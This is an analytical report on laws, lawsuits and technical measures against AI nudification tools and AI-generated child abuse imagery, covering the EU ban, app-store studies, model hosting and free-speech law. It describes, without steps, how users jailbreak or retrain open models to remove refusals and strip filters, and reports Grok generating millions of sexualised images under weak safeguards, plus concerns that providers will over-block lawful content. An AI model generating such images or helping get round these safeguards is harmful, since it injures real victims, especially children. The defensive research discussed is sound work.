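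He may still be committing a crime. The European Union leaves criminal prosecution possible in recital 15, but protects people from being punished twice for the same conduct. Recital 16 preserves the victim's remedies under national law, such as the right to one's own image. The ban helps the classmate mainly by making it harder for the boy to find a tool.

### Enforcement and fines

Köver writes that national authorities oversee the AI Act's prohibitions, while the Commission's AI Office coordinates. In Germany this is the job of the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work. But the amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive power to supervise systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

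That division would help in a case like Grok's, where Ofcom could investigate X but not xAI. The AI Office supervises a chatbot built into a very large platform, and it can also supervise the chatbot's separate website if one corporate group developed both the model and the product. A national authority will usually supervise a small nudification app that runs on somebody else's open-weight model.

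The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, order a company to give it access to an AI system, and make a company's promises legally binding. If the ban had applied in January, the office could have made X's announcement about revealing clothing binding, to the extent that the edits fell under the ban, and fined X for breaking it. If a national authority suspects a company that the AI Office supervises of breaking the law, it can ask the office to act. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will, which is a long time given how much harm Grok's image editor did in a few days.

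Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The maximum fine for large companies is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky points out, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, while a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which it might earn back in a month.

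An order to withdraw the product matters more to such a business than the fine. But many of these sites are run from outside the EU by people who are hard to identify, and the sites can return under new names. The Commission evidently expects this, since it sent questions to app stores, Google Search and Meta on the day the ban took effect.

The ban applies to foreign companies that supply the EU market, but the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) points out that companies based in the EU can still develop prohibited systems and export them. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by EDRi, Amnesty International and other groups, calls this profiting from human rights violations abroad. A tool built in Germany and sold only in Brazil could still be used to make a fake nude image of a child in Berlin if someone in Brazil has her photograph.

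### British, Australian and American laws

Britain's law on abuse-image tools depends on the tool's purpose. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025 and which became law in April 2026, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence was five years in prison.

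The bill's definition of a tool included information in electronic form, so a file of fine-tuned parameters could qualify even if nobody had built an app around it, and possessing the file could be an offence. This covers an offender who adapts a model at home far more directly than the EU ban does. But the offence would not apply to a company that releases a general image generator with no filters, because the company has neither made nor adapted it for abuse.

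In December 2025 the British government announced that it would outlaw nudification tools as well. During the Grok scandal in January 2026, ministers said they would use the same bill to criminalise supplying tools designed to make intimate images without consent. A test based on what a tool is designed to do suits an app with one function, but it is a poor fit for Grok, which people also use for other tasks, such as writing emails.

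Under the September draft, Australia's new power over nudification services applies if nudification is either the predominant purpose or the predominant use of a service. The use test makes it easier to act against a provider that disguises its purpose, because the regulator needs only to show what most people do with the service, though it may struggle to get the figures. The power leads to the removal of an app or a link, but does not make building the tool a crime.

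In the US state of Tennessee, it has been a felony since July 2025 to possess, distribute or produce technology specifically designed to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's law on unfair business practices. By the middle of 2025, ten of the sites were offline or closed to users in California. A California law that took effect in January 2026 extends liability to companies that knowingly help nudification services operate.

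The lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon brought over Grok's missing safeguards are closer to the EU's approach. They rely on general consumer law, which doesn't specify what protection an image editor needs, so a court will have to decide.

| Law or lawsuit | What triggers it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban, tools intended for forbidden images | Purpose | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
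| EU ban, general tools without adequate safeguards | Design | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| EU ban, deployers | Use | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| British offence, abuse-image tools | Purpose | In the bill that became law on 29 April 2026 |
| British offence, nudification tools | Purpose | Government promised in January 2026 to legislate through the same bill |
| Australian power over nudification services | Purpose or predominant use | Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026 |
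| Tennessee law | Purpose | In force since July 2025 |
| San Francisco lawsuit | Purpose | Filed in August 2024; ten of 16 sites gone or blocked in California by mid-2025 |
| Virginia and Oregon lawsuits | Design | Filed on 23 November 2026 |

A test of purpose is easy to justify, because nobody has a legitimate interest in selling a tool for abusing children. It also poses no threat to developers of ordinary tools. Its weakness is that people can do the same harm with a general product, as they did with Grok. Only the EU's design test and the two American lawsuits can hold the provider of such a product responsible for missing safeguards.

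The EU is less strict about images that already exist. Shultz and colleagues note that British and American rules now give platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images made without consent, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

### "Reasonable and adequate"

The design test depends on a phrase that the Regulation never defines precisely, and companies still cannot look up how many failures their filters are allowed. EDRi and its partners warn that broad terms will encourage providers to filter too much, which would harm sex workers, sexual health information and research. They also argue that a company should not be liable merely because someone can "jailbreak" a general system (get round its safeguards) or adapt it for abuse.

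Open standards like this are common in product safety law. EU law requires consumer products to be safe under normal and reasonably foreseeable use, without listing every possible danger. Since 1974, British employers have had to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Lawmakers use such phrases because a fixed list soon goes out of date. A list of approved image filters would do so particularly quickly, and offenders could use it to learn which defences to expect.

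Under the recitals, a provider does not become liable just because somebody once jailbroke its tool, which answers part of EDRi's point. But ignoring a well-known trick that needs no technical skill does count against a provider. That seems right for a photo editor used by millions of people, because its provider can change the filter for everyone at once.

Toaster makers, however, can rely on detailed technical standards, testing laboratories and decades of court decisions to work out what the general duty to make safe products requires, and a manufacturer that follows the right standard can usually presume that its product complies. Providers of image generators have nothing comparable for Article 5. They face fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover but no penalty for refusing harmless requests, so a cautious company will block more than it needs to. This will mostly affect adults who want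 lawful sexual or medical images, because a filter aimed only at sexual images of children blocks much less lawful material.

EDRi also argues that the emphasis on body parts misses the real issue for adult victims, which is consent, and the bikini example supports this. A woman whose colleague makes a picture of her in transparent underwear has not consented either, but whether the ban protects her depends on what the picture reveals.

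Some of this uncertainty comes from the way lawmakers passed the ban. EDRi objects that they attached it to a package meant for technical simplification and bypassed the AI Act's procedure for adding prohibitions, which would have allowed proper public consultation. The European Commission is consulting the public now, after the ban has taken effect. It published draft guidelines on 2 December and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

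Guidelines cannot change the law, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what it means. But they could make the standard much easier to apply by including a request that providers disclose their filters' false positive and false negative rates, and how long they take to fix a reported gap.

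## Open models, hosting sites and app stores

The provider of a hosted image editor can fix a gap in its filters for every user at once, but nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. According to Kale and colleagues, most AI-generated abuse material, and most models adapted to produce it, come from open models. But people still have to find a model or an app, usually through a website, a store, a search engine or an advertisement, and the companies that run those can act.

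### After the weights are public

Some developers publish a safety filter with an open model, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out. A developer can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain it. Offenders don't need programming skills to do this, because they use ready-made software with a graphical interface. Kale and colleagues want regulators to find out what the makers of such software do to prevent misuse.

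The developer also can no longer limit misuse by monitoring how people use the tool. In the earlier example, a hosted service could close the account after three refused requests, long before the user's 299th try, but the developer cannot count tries or ban the user on a private copy.

Duties to monitor, report and repair therefore achieve little once a model is public. The developer's choices before release matter more, although the EU ban may not make the developer responsible for what others fine-tune the model to do.

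### Models that resist fine-tuning

The most direct remedy would be a model that people cannot retrain for abuse. In 2023 Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing" models, which perform badly when somebody fine-tunes them for a forbidden task. Their method includes a simulated attack in the model's own training:

1. The software copies the model and briefly trains the copy on the forbidden task, as an attacker would.
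2. It measures how well the copy has learned the task.
3. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would work less well next time, while keeping the model good at its ordinary task.
4. It repeats the process many times.

Write θ for the model's parameters and A(θ) for the parameters after the simulated attack. In simplified form, the software tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

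L_ordinary(θ) − λ · L_forbidden(A(θ))

Each L measures how many errors the model makes on a task. The first term falls as the model improves at its ordinary task. The minus sign means the total also falls when the attacked copy makes more errors on the forbidden task, and the number λ sets how much this counts.

Henderson's team tested the idea on a small language model that read short biographies. The model could still identify a person's profession but was hard to retrain to identify their gender. Kale and colleagues report that other researchers have since tried similar approaches on diffusion models.

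That is still a long way from protecting children. Sorting biographies is a much narrower task than drawing pictures, and an image model would have to resist learning a combination of subjects while still being able to learn each one separately. Little work has been done on resisting lightweight fine-tuning, which takes less computing power because it trains a small add-on instead of changing the whole model. Offenders often use this method, and a defence designed against full retraining may not stop it.

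The law makes the first two steps of the method especially difficult for AI-CSAM. To simulate the attack, a developer would have to train the copy on abuse images and then generate more to see what the copy had learned. Both are illegal, apart from narrow exceptions for training.

Developers could simulate a fine-tuning attack with a harmless proxy, but a model that resists learning the proxy might not resist learning the real target. Kale and colleagues suggest that developers work with hotlines and the police. They also call for methods that don't need abuse material at all. Until one of these approaches works, no developer will know how to meet a rule that makes resistance to fine-tuning a condition of release. A regulator could more reasonably ask developers to publish how much fine-tuning their safeguards withstood in tests with proxies.

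Other researchers are trying to protect the photograph instead of the model. Their software makes changes to a picture that people can't see but that cause image-editing software to fail. A social network could apply this to every picture a child posts, and in principle it could work against open models as well as hosted ones. The Australian Federal Police and Monash University have worked on such a method. But some researchers have found that simple processing removes the protection, and little protection of this kind exists yet for video. Researchers also can't fully test whether the method protects children without trying to create the images it is supposed to prevent.

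### Model-hosting sites

A hosting site can refuse a model or take it down before many people have found it. Kale and colleagues write that hosts such as Hugging Face generally prohibit outside developers' models that can produce AI-CSAM, but enforce these rules unevenly. Most hosts don't test a model before offering it for download, and remove it only after someone flags it. Australia's standard doesn't expressly require such testing.

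Testing every upload would be expensive, because people create and upload thousands of models, apps and services a day. Some hosts instead check uploads against a list of hashes of models that offenders are known to have adapted for abuse, and block any match. This is quick, and nobody has to run the model or see an image.

These lists use cryptographic hashes, so they miss a model that someone has altered even slightly, although it may generate the same images. Models have no well-tested equivalent of the perceptual hashes used for photographs, and Kale and colleagues call for research on one.

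Researchers are exploring ways to recognise an altered model by what it does. One method compares its outputs with those of a model it may derive from, but the host first has to guess which model that is. Another compares a model's internal workings before and after fine-tuning to find out what the extra training added. Researchers have barely tried this with image generators, especially those altered by lightweight fine-tuning.

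Even a list of exact hashes is hard to compile, because some of the worst models circulate only on hidden sites dedicated to child abuse, where a researcher risks prosecution and trauma. A host can more easily search the names and descriptions that uploaders write. Someone who wants strangers to download a nudification model has to indicate what it does, so a simple text search will find some of these models. It won't find a model with an innocent name whose uploader shares the link in a private group.

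There is little public data on removals. The companies in Thorn's first progress update had together removed hundreds of models built to create abuse imagery, but that total doesn't show how often people had downloaded the models first. A model that a host removes after a year counts the same as one it removes after an hour, even though it may have reached thousands of people by then. The number of downloads before each removal would be a much better measure, and hosts could publish it.

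Removals are also less effective when each site acts alone. After Civitai banned models of real people, users moved 5,000 of them to another host. Kale and colleagues want hosts to agree on common rules and enforce them consistently. If the second host had also prohibited those models, a shared hash list would have let it block every unaltered copy automatically.

### What a 13-year-old could download

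Many schoolchildren have a phone with an app store, though most will never visit a model-hosting site. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American group that investigates large technology companies, has studied the two main app stores three times in 2026. In January it found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could make sexualised images of women without their consent, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). In April, 404 Media reported that about 40 per cent of the apps TTP tested from the top ten search results could make women appear nude or scantily clad. The stores' own advertisements and search suggestions led to more such apps. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* adds that 31 of the apps TTP identified were rated suitable for minors.

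The third study, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (19 October 2026), examined what a child could reach. The researchers created four accounts for an invented 13-year-old American boy, two with Apple and two with Google. They turned on parental controls for one account with each company, which limited him to apps rated suitable for his age and required a parent's approval for downloads and purchases. Neither company suggested these controls during account setup.

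Each account searched for 14 terms, some explicit and others ordinary phrases about editing photos. Both stores blocked four explicit terms, and Apple blocked a fifth. The researchers downloaded and tested the first 15 apps from each search that worked, using AI-generated pictures of adult women. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) gives the results for each account:

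| Store | Apps reached without parental controls | Apps reached with parental controls |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 61 | 24 |
| Google Play | 47 | 51 |

The four accounts together found 135 different apps, some of which appeared on more than one account. The ten searches that worked on Google Play returned at most 150 results in total, so at least a third of the apps found there by the account with parental controls could make sexualised images. Apple's parental controls cut the number of such apps by about 60 per cent. Google's made no useful difference, and the four extra apps may only reflect changes in search results.

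Both stores rely largely on developers' own descriptions to set age ratings. If a developer describes an undressing app as a harmless photo editor, the store may rate it as suitable for a 13-year-old, and the parental controls will let it through. The researchers also acted as the parent and approved each download that the rating allowed. A stricter parent would have stopped some of these, but one who saw only a photo editor rated for children would have had little reason to refuse. Paid features that the boy bought with gift cards did not trigger an alert. Apple told the researchers that those purchases should have needed approval and that it was investigating.

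The study used a broad definition of a nudification app that included apps that could put a person in a bikini or lingerie. The researchers did not specify how many of the 135 could produce full nudity, and Apple objected to applying the label to some of the editing apps. The researchers never tested whether the apps would reject a photograph of a child, because if an app had processed the photograph, the test could have been a crime.

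### How much the apps earn

Tech Transparency Project reports that the 135 apps have a combined 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue worldwide, citing data from the analytics firm AppMagic. Both totals are approximate, because such firms don't have the stores' sales records and must estimate downloads and revenue, largely from public information such as an app's place in the store rankings.

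The download figures are also weak evidence of how many people use the apps for nudification. The average is about 41 million downloads per app, which suggests that the list includes very popular general-purpose editors. *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads* (Ticong, 2026) put the total for the apps TTP had found by April at 483 million. An elevenfold rise in six months is much more likely to come from a different list of apps than from a surge in abuse. Some accounts also misread the $3.9 billion revenue figure. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), a campaigner's opinion article, describes it as money that Apple and Google made, but it is the apps' revenue, and the stores keep a commission.

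### How Apple and Google responded

Apple and Google replied that they already prohibit nudification apps. Google said it had suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted related search terms. According to EconoTimes, Apple had removed 25 of the apps and Google six by 28 September, which left more than 100 of the 135 in at least one store. The removed apps kept working on the researchers' phones. People who have already installed such an app can keep using it unless the company that runs its servers shuts them down or the store disables installed copies.

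Three days after TTP asked Apple for comment, Apple tightened its rules for developers. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) compares Apple's announcement of 16 October with the rules themselves. According to the announcement, apps must "proactively prevent and remove" intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. The rule lists such images among the problems that apps with user-made content can cause. It requires much the same safeguards as before, including a filter, a way to report content and a way to block abusive users. Apple may remove a developer from the store if it doesn't fix a violation after a warning.

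Apple's rule is a private design requirement because it makes developers build safeguards into an app before anyone can download it. However, it doesn't set a maximum failure rate or require developers to test what their editing tools can do to a photograph. Under a further change, Apple will also block apps that facilitate child exploitation even if developers distribute them outside the App Store.

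Another new guideline restates a ban on apps that hide features from Apple's reviewers. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation that found more than 400 connected apps and web domains, many of which posed as everyday services such as language lessons. Under certain conditions, the apps opened a tool that made explicit images and videos from uploaded photographs. Advertisements on Meta's platforms led people to the apps, and users could pay through Apple and Google. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens in a week.

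Tsai argues that Apple's reviewers can't prevent this kind of deception, only punish it afterwards. That is true of a single check before approval, but a store could also test apps after approval, from ordinary accounts that a developer can't recognise, much as TTP did. It could start with apps that advertise heavily or let users upload pictures of people.

So far, app stores have often removed nudify apps after outsiders found them. In July, Apple removed several after legal action, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026). In August, it removed one promoted in Meta ads, as *Apple pulls AI 'nudify' app promoted in Meta ads* (Mendes, 2026) reported. It removed 19 more after WIRED's investigation, according to *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (AppleInsider, 2026).

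Stricter enforcement can also hurt honest developers. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, describes a photo-app developer who lost every app they had published. In its letter, Apple accused the developer of misleading behaviour but did not identify an app, a date or a specific violation. Shoemaker wrote many of the original guidelines and says he kept them vague so that reviewers could use their judgement. A store that imposes such a severe penalty should at least tell developers what its reviewers found and let someone outside the review team hear an appeal.

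### The European Commission's questions

On 2 December, the day the EU ban took effect, the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they have properly assessed the risk that nudification apps on their services fuel violence against women and girls, and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

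The Commission made the requests under the Digital Services Act, which lets it question companies that distribute or advertise a nudification tool they didn't build. The AI Act's ban on supplying such systems may not cover these companies. A request for information isn't a finding that a company broke the law, and the Commission has not yet published any answers. In the United States, lawmakers have warned Apple and other technology companies that Congress will act if they don't crack down, according to AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026).

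### Do open models make these restrictions pointless?

Restrictions on hosted editors and app stores may seem to inconvenience only honest customers if anyone can run an open model in private. Some evidence supports this. Most AI-CSAM comes from open models, models that Civitai banned reappeared elsewhere within months, and an American law did not suppress activity on the three forums that Cuevas and Ribeiro studied. Removing apps will hardly affect an adult who fine-tunes a model on pictures of a known victim, because he doesn't need an app store.

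A 14-year-old who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate relies on an app that someone else has built, advertised and put in a store. If the store removes the app, he has to find a working website and trust it with his phone and perhaps a payment. Removing the app will therefore deter some pupils, but not all.

Thorn's survey gives some support for this, because most of the young people who admitted making such images had learned of the tools through app stores, search engines and social media. But that finding comes from only about 24 people, if the whole sample of 1,200 answered the question. The European Commission also says that app stores are often the main route to these apps, but gives no figures in its announcement. TTP measured what a teenager could download, but not how many teenagers do so or what they make.

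The surge on X is stronger evidence that convenience matters. Open models and nudification sites had existed for years before X introduced its editor, so many people who asked Grok for sexualised images could presumably have used another tool earlier. Nobody knows how many had already done so, and the public audience on X also attracted users, so the surge doesn't measure the effect of convenience alone.

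Research on online piracy gives a better idea of what happens when access becomes harder. Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang studied what British internet users did after courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. When providers blocked one very popular site in 2012, its users mostly moved to other piracy sites or got round the block. When providers blocked 19 sites in 2013, piracy fell, and former users of those sites increased their use of paid streaming services by about 12 per cent. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who can't pirate a film can pay to watch it, whereas a boy who wants to humiliate a classmate has no lawful substitute. Still, the findings suggest that removing one app will mostly send users to another, while removing most such apps from stores, search results and advertisements at once could make many users give up.

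Kale and colleagues warn that banning ready-made nudification apps would achieve less if AI coding tools made them as easy to build as to download, though they had seen no sign that offenders against children were using the tools this way. Companies that provide hosted coding tools can refuse such requests, so a design requirement could also apply to them.

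## Should a capability be removed altogether?

Filters, hosting rules and app-store checks all let some abuse through, so some child-protection groups want providers to remove dangerous functions completely. A provider can leave out a feature or make the model unable to produce abusive images, but fine-tuning can restore a removed capability if the model is open-weight.

People who argue about removal often have different functions in mind:

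- nudification of identifiable people, whatever their age;
- any sexual output, including pictures of invented adults;
- any edit to a picture of a minor, including harmless edits;
- any depiction of children at all.

A good reason to ban nudification may be a poor reason to stop a model from drawing a child at a birthday party.

### Functions with almost no legitimate use

In February 2026 a coalition led by the children's rights charity 5Rights asked EU lawmakers to ban both nudifying systems and nudifying functions in other products. Its argument has two premises and a conclusion:

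1. Banning a function costs society little if people use it for almost nothing except abuse.
2. Undressing a photographed person is such a function.
3. Lawmakers should therefore ban it.

Manon Letouche, head of EU affairs at the charity 5Rights Foundation, defends the second premise in its *5Rights’ Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain*, saying these systems "serve no purpose other than exploit women and children".

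The case for removing the capability is hard to dispute for images of children, but there are a few exceptions for adults. A surgeon might want to show a patient the likely result of breast reconstruction, and some adults may want nude pictures of themselves. A general-purpose tool can't easily distinguish these uses from abuse, because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has consented. A specialist service that verified identity and consent could still allow these uses.

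The US state of Minnesota has banned companies from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts if the original picture did not show them. The law took effect on 1 August 2026, and *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) says it passed by 197 votes to 1. The company that provides the tool faces a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use.

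Grok's developer, xAI, sued five days before the law took effect. Its complaint, quoted by Columbia Gorge News, objects that the law also bans images that are consensual, non-sexual or never shared. Fortune (2026) reports a further objection, that the definition of intimate parts covers areas people routinely show in public. That criticism is fair, because the definition includes the "groin" and "inner thigh" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt*). A clothing app could therefore break the law by showing a customer in running shorts if the uploaded photograph showed the customer in jeans. The EU's shorter list of body parts avoids this problem.

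xAI also warned that Minnesotans would lose satirical pictures, restored or animated family photographs, and other creative projects (MPR News, 2026). The law doesn't target any of these. xAI would block them only if it thought its filters were too imprecise to risk a $500,000 penalty, so which lawful uses are lost depends on the size of the penalty as well as on how the law defines what it bans.

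### What American free-speech law allows

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, so an American provider may remove any capability it likes. A law that orders providers to remove one has to withstand a First Amendment challenge, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the images show a real child.

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual material made with real children, because making it abuses them and circulating it adds to the harm. Obscenity is a separate category that covers sexual material that appeals to "prurient interest", is patently offensive, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Governments can ban its sale, but under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) they cannot punish people for keeping it at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court declined to extend that protection to abuse images of real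 children.

The main limit on laws about synthetic images comes from *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress had banned computer-generated images that appeared to show a minor in sexually explicit conduct, even if no child was involved and the image was not obscene. The government argued that such images could help offenders groom children, encourage abuse, support the market for real abuse material, and make that material harder to prosecute. The Supreme Court rejected all four arguments and struck down the ban. It did not rule on altered pictures of real children, which it considered closer to the material in *Ferber*.

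Congress responded in 2003 by banning obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists. A federal appeals court applied this law to AI in August 2026. Prosecutors alleged that Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, had used an open-weight model on his laptop to make sexual images of invented children and had sent some to a real minor. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, explained that the court had to dismiss the charge of possessing the images at home because of *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition*. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor remain. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, by the American child-protection group PACT, notes that the ruling covers only images that don't depict a particular child.

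| Image | Making or sharing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a real child | Crime | Crime |
| Sexualised alteration of a real child's picture | Banned by a federal law that the Supreme Court did not review in 2002 | Banned by the same law |
| Invented child, obscene | Crime | Protected, according to the court in Anderegg's case |
| Invented child, not obscene | Protected | Protected |

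Other recent cases confirm that people can go to prison for obscene images of children who don't exist. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit also rejected a free-speech challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene drawings. His lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). In June 2026, a jury convicted a man who had used an AI image site to depict female celebrities as abused minors, according to the Justice Department.

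The Anderegg ruling does little to prevent a ban on tools. The full opinion, reprinted in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), cites earlier decisions that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to be supplied with it. *Free Speech Coalition* is a much bigger obstacle, because a law that made providers remove all sexual output, or all depictions of children, would mostly suppress pictures that Americans may lawfully make and share. A ban on nudifying real children is much easier to defend.

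Minnesota's broader ban, which also covers adults, is now being tested in court. A district judge refused to block it in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the free-speech claim was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on 2 October while the case continues. An interviewee on MPR News (2026) had earlier thought the ban would be easier to defend than a Californian law on election deepfakes, which a court had blocked, because political speech gets stronger protection.

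Some lawyers want the Supreme Court to revisit its 2002 decision. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the justices could not have imagined AI-CSAM on today's scale. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the court to clarify the law. Two of the three judges in Anderegg's case also asked for guidance. They suggested that AI-CSAM may increase demand for real abuse images if developers train models on them, an argument the government had not raised.

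### An image cannot be taken back

Another argument for removal concerns timing:

1. A sexual image of a child harms that child, and copies can survive any later deletion.
2. Taking down the image or punishing its maker comes too late to prevent this.
3. Providers should therefore prevent the image from existing, by removing the capability if necessary.

Colm Gannon, who runs the Australian branch of the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, writes in the branch's *Grok, guardrails, and the cost of 'move fast' AI* (2026) that these harms follow children into their schools and homes "for life". *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) counts making such an image as a harm even if nobody distributes it, because some countries punish people for storing and viewing it privately.

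Survivors of earlier abuse have a particular stake in this decision, because offenders can generate new pictures of them that are not on any hash list. Kale and colleagues want AI companies to ask survivors what they think of training data that developers have only partly cleaned. Survivors may well disagree with an engineer about whether removing 99.9 per cent of abuse images is good enough.

Permanence makes each failure worse, but it isn't a reason to prefer removal to a good filter, because a filter also acts before the user receives the image. The argument also depends on the picture showing a real child. If the child is invented, the case for removal has to rest on the image's indirect effects, which some people claim are beneficial.

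### Could synthetic images replace real abuse?

Image tools should not be able to generate sexual material depicting children. Such material can harm real children even when the scene is invented. Offenders have trained models on images of known abuse victims and have turned ordinary photos of children into sexual images. Realistic fakes also make it harder for investigators to identify children who need help. Filtering prompts and outputs is not enough for models that people can download, because users can remove the filters. "Safety by Design for Generative AI: Preventing Child Sexual Abuse", published by Thorn and All Tech Is Human in 2024, recommends that developers remove abuse material from training data and keep images of children separate from adult sexual content, so that models are less able to combine the two.

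In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) review the evidence and reject this claim. They found few academics who fully support it, but mention anecdotal reports that some people in the technology industry treat sexual images of fictional minors as a lower priority. They also cite a survey in which 40 per cent of British adults either thought AI-CSAM was legal or weren't sure.

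The best evidence for substitution comes from country-level data. Milton Diamond and colleagues reported in 2011 that child sexual abuse fell in the Czech Republic after pornography, including child abuse material, became easy to obtain. But this followed the end of communist rule, when much else in Czech life also changed, including policing and crime reporting. Ó Ciardha and colleagues rightly treat such natural experiments with caution.

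The evidence against substitution comes mostly from offenders. In 2022, Insoll and colleagues published an anonymous survey of people who used abuse material on the dark web. Those who viewed it more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to have sought contact with children. This doesn't show that viewing caused them to seek contact, because people who already intend to abuse children may also view more. The IWF has also found offenders discussing the use of AI images to draw others towards real abuse material, but those discussions don't show whether this works.

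The judges in Anderegg's case also looked at some of the research and found it inconclusive. One American government study found that 43.9 per cent of people convicted of possessing child abuse material had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during the offence. An earlier government review concluded that viewing such material does not cause people to commit sex offences in the absence of other risk factors.

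The Supreme Court made a kind of substitution argument in 2002, reasoning that few pornographers would risk abusing real children if computer images would do. Convincing images are now easy to make, but AI stills were only 1 per cent of the abuse images that the IWF acted on in 2025. This suggests that synthetic images have not replaced real ones so far, but it is weak evidence against substitution, since old photographs circulate for decades and hotlines see only part of the market.

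The strongest reply from Ó Ciardha and colleagues is that models that can draw an invented child can also depict a known victim or make a fake nude of a classmate, and that teenagers use these models too. Even if an invented image kept one man from abusing a child, a publicly available tool would still let others harm real children.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues leave room for research into carefully controlled material for therapy, as long as it neither depicts real children nor derives from pictures of them. A general image model couldn't meet that condition, because it learned what children look like from photographs of real ones. The paper by Kale and colleagues cites this review as significant evidence that AI-CSAM is harmful, but the two papers are not independent, because Portnoff, who works for Thorn, co-wrote both.

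### Small failure rates and large numbers

Minnesota's attorney general supports the state's ban with the estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Scale provides another argument for removal:

1. Every filter misses some abusive requests.
2. On a service with millions of users, even a tiny failure rate can leave many victims.
3. The provider should therefore remove the function instead of filtering it.

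The earlier calculation of filter errors showed that the first two premises are correct. But Grok's output shows what happens when safeguards are weak or missing, not how many images a good filter would let through.

In its complaint against Minnesota, xAI wrote that in 2026 it had suspended over 50,000 accounts and made over 70,000 reports, which had led to at least 244 arrests. These figures show that xAI now acts against some offenders, but not how many images those users obtained first.

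Removing a capability often still depends on a filter. An image editor that refuses to undress anyone has to recognise such requests, however users word them. Refusing all of them is more reliable than allowing some, because the software doesn't also have to judge the age or consent of the person pictured. A provider can avoid relying on a filter only by removing a much broader feature, such as all photo uploads.

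### A capability that nobody may test

The legal limits on testing lead to a further argument:

1. A provider should release a tool only after tests have shown that it is safe.
2. In most countries, developers may not test directly whether a model can produce AI-CSAM.
3. Nobody can therefore certify a model that might have this capability, so its developer should remove the capability.

Kale and colleagues accept much of this. They want strong guarantees, and say it isn't clear how anyone could test a model exhaustively without generating illegal images. They ask for secure testing by vetted institutions, and for legal liability for anyone who intentionally builds or distributes a model to produce AI-CSAM or nudify pictures of children. However, they don't conclude that every developer must remove the capability.

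The same obstacle prevents a developer from certifying that it has removed the capability, because it can't lawfully test for the capability directly. It can, however, remove an ingredient that it may lawfully test for, such as adult nudity. The argument is therefore a better guide to who should bear the burden of proof than to what should be removed.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often make whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it. The same reasoning can apply to image generators:

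1. Whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should be responsible for preventing it.
2. A provider can change its tool once for every user, whereas a child would have to keep every photograph of themselves away from classmates and the internet.
3. The provider should therefore prevent the harm, even if that means removing the function.

Gannon holds a version of this view, writing that people could have foreseen the misuse of Grok "from day one" and that responsibility belongs with the companies able to prevent it. He reads the eSafety Commissioner's response to Grok as a demand that providers anticipate misuse. Some people who say they are victims also hold xAI responsible. In its first response to xAI's lawsuit, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office listed cases that anonymous plaintiffs had brought against the company in California and Arkansas.

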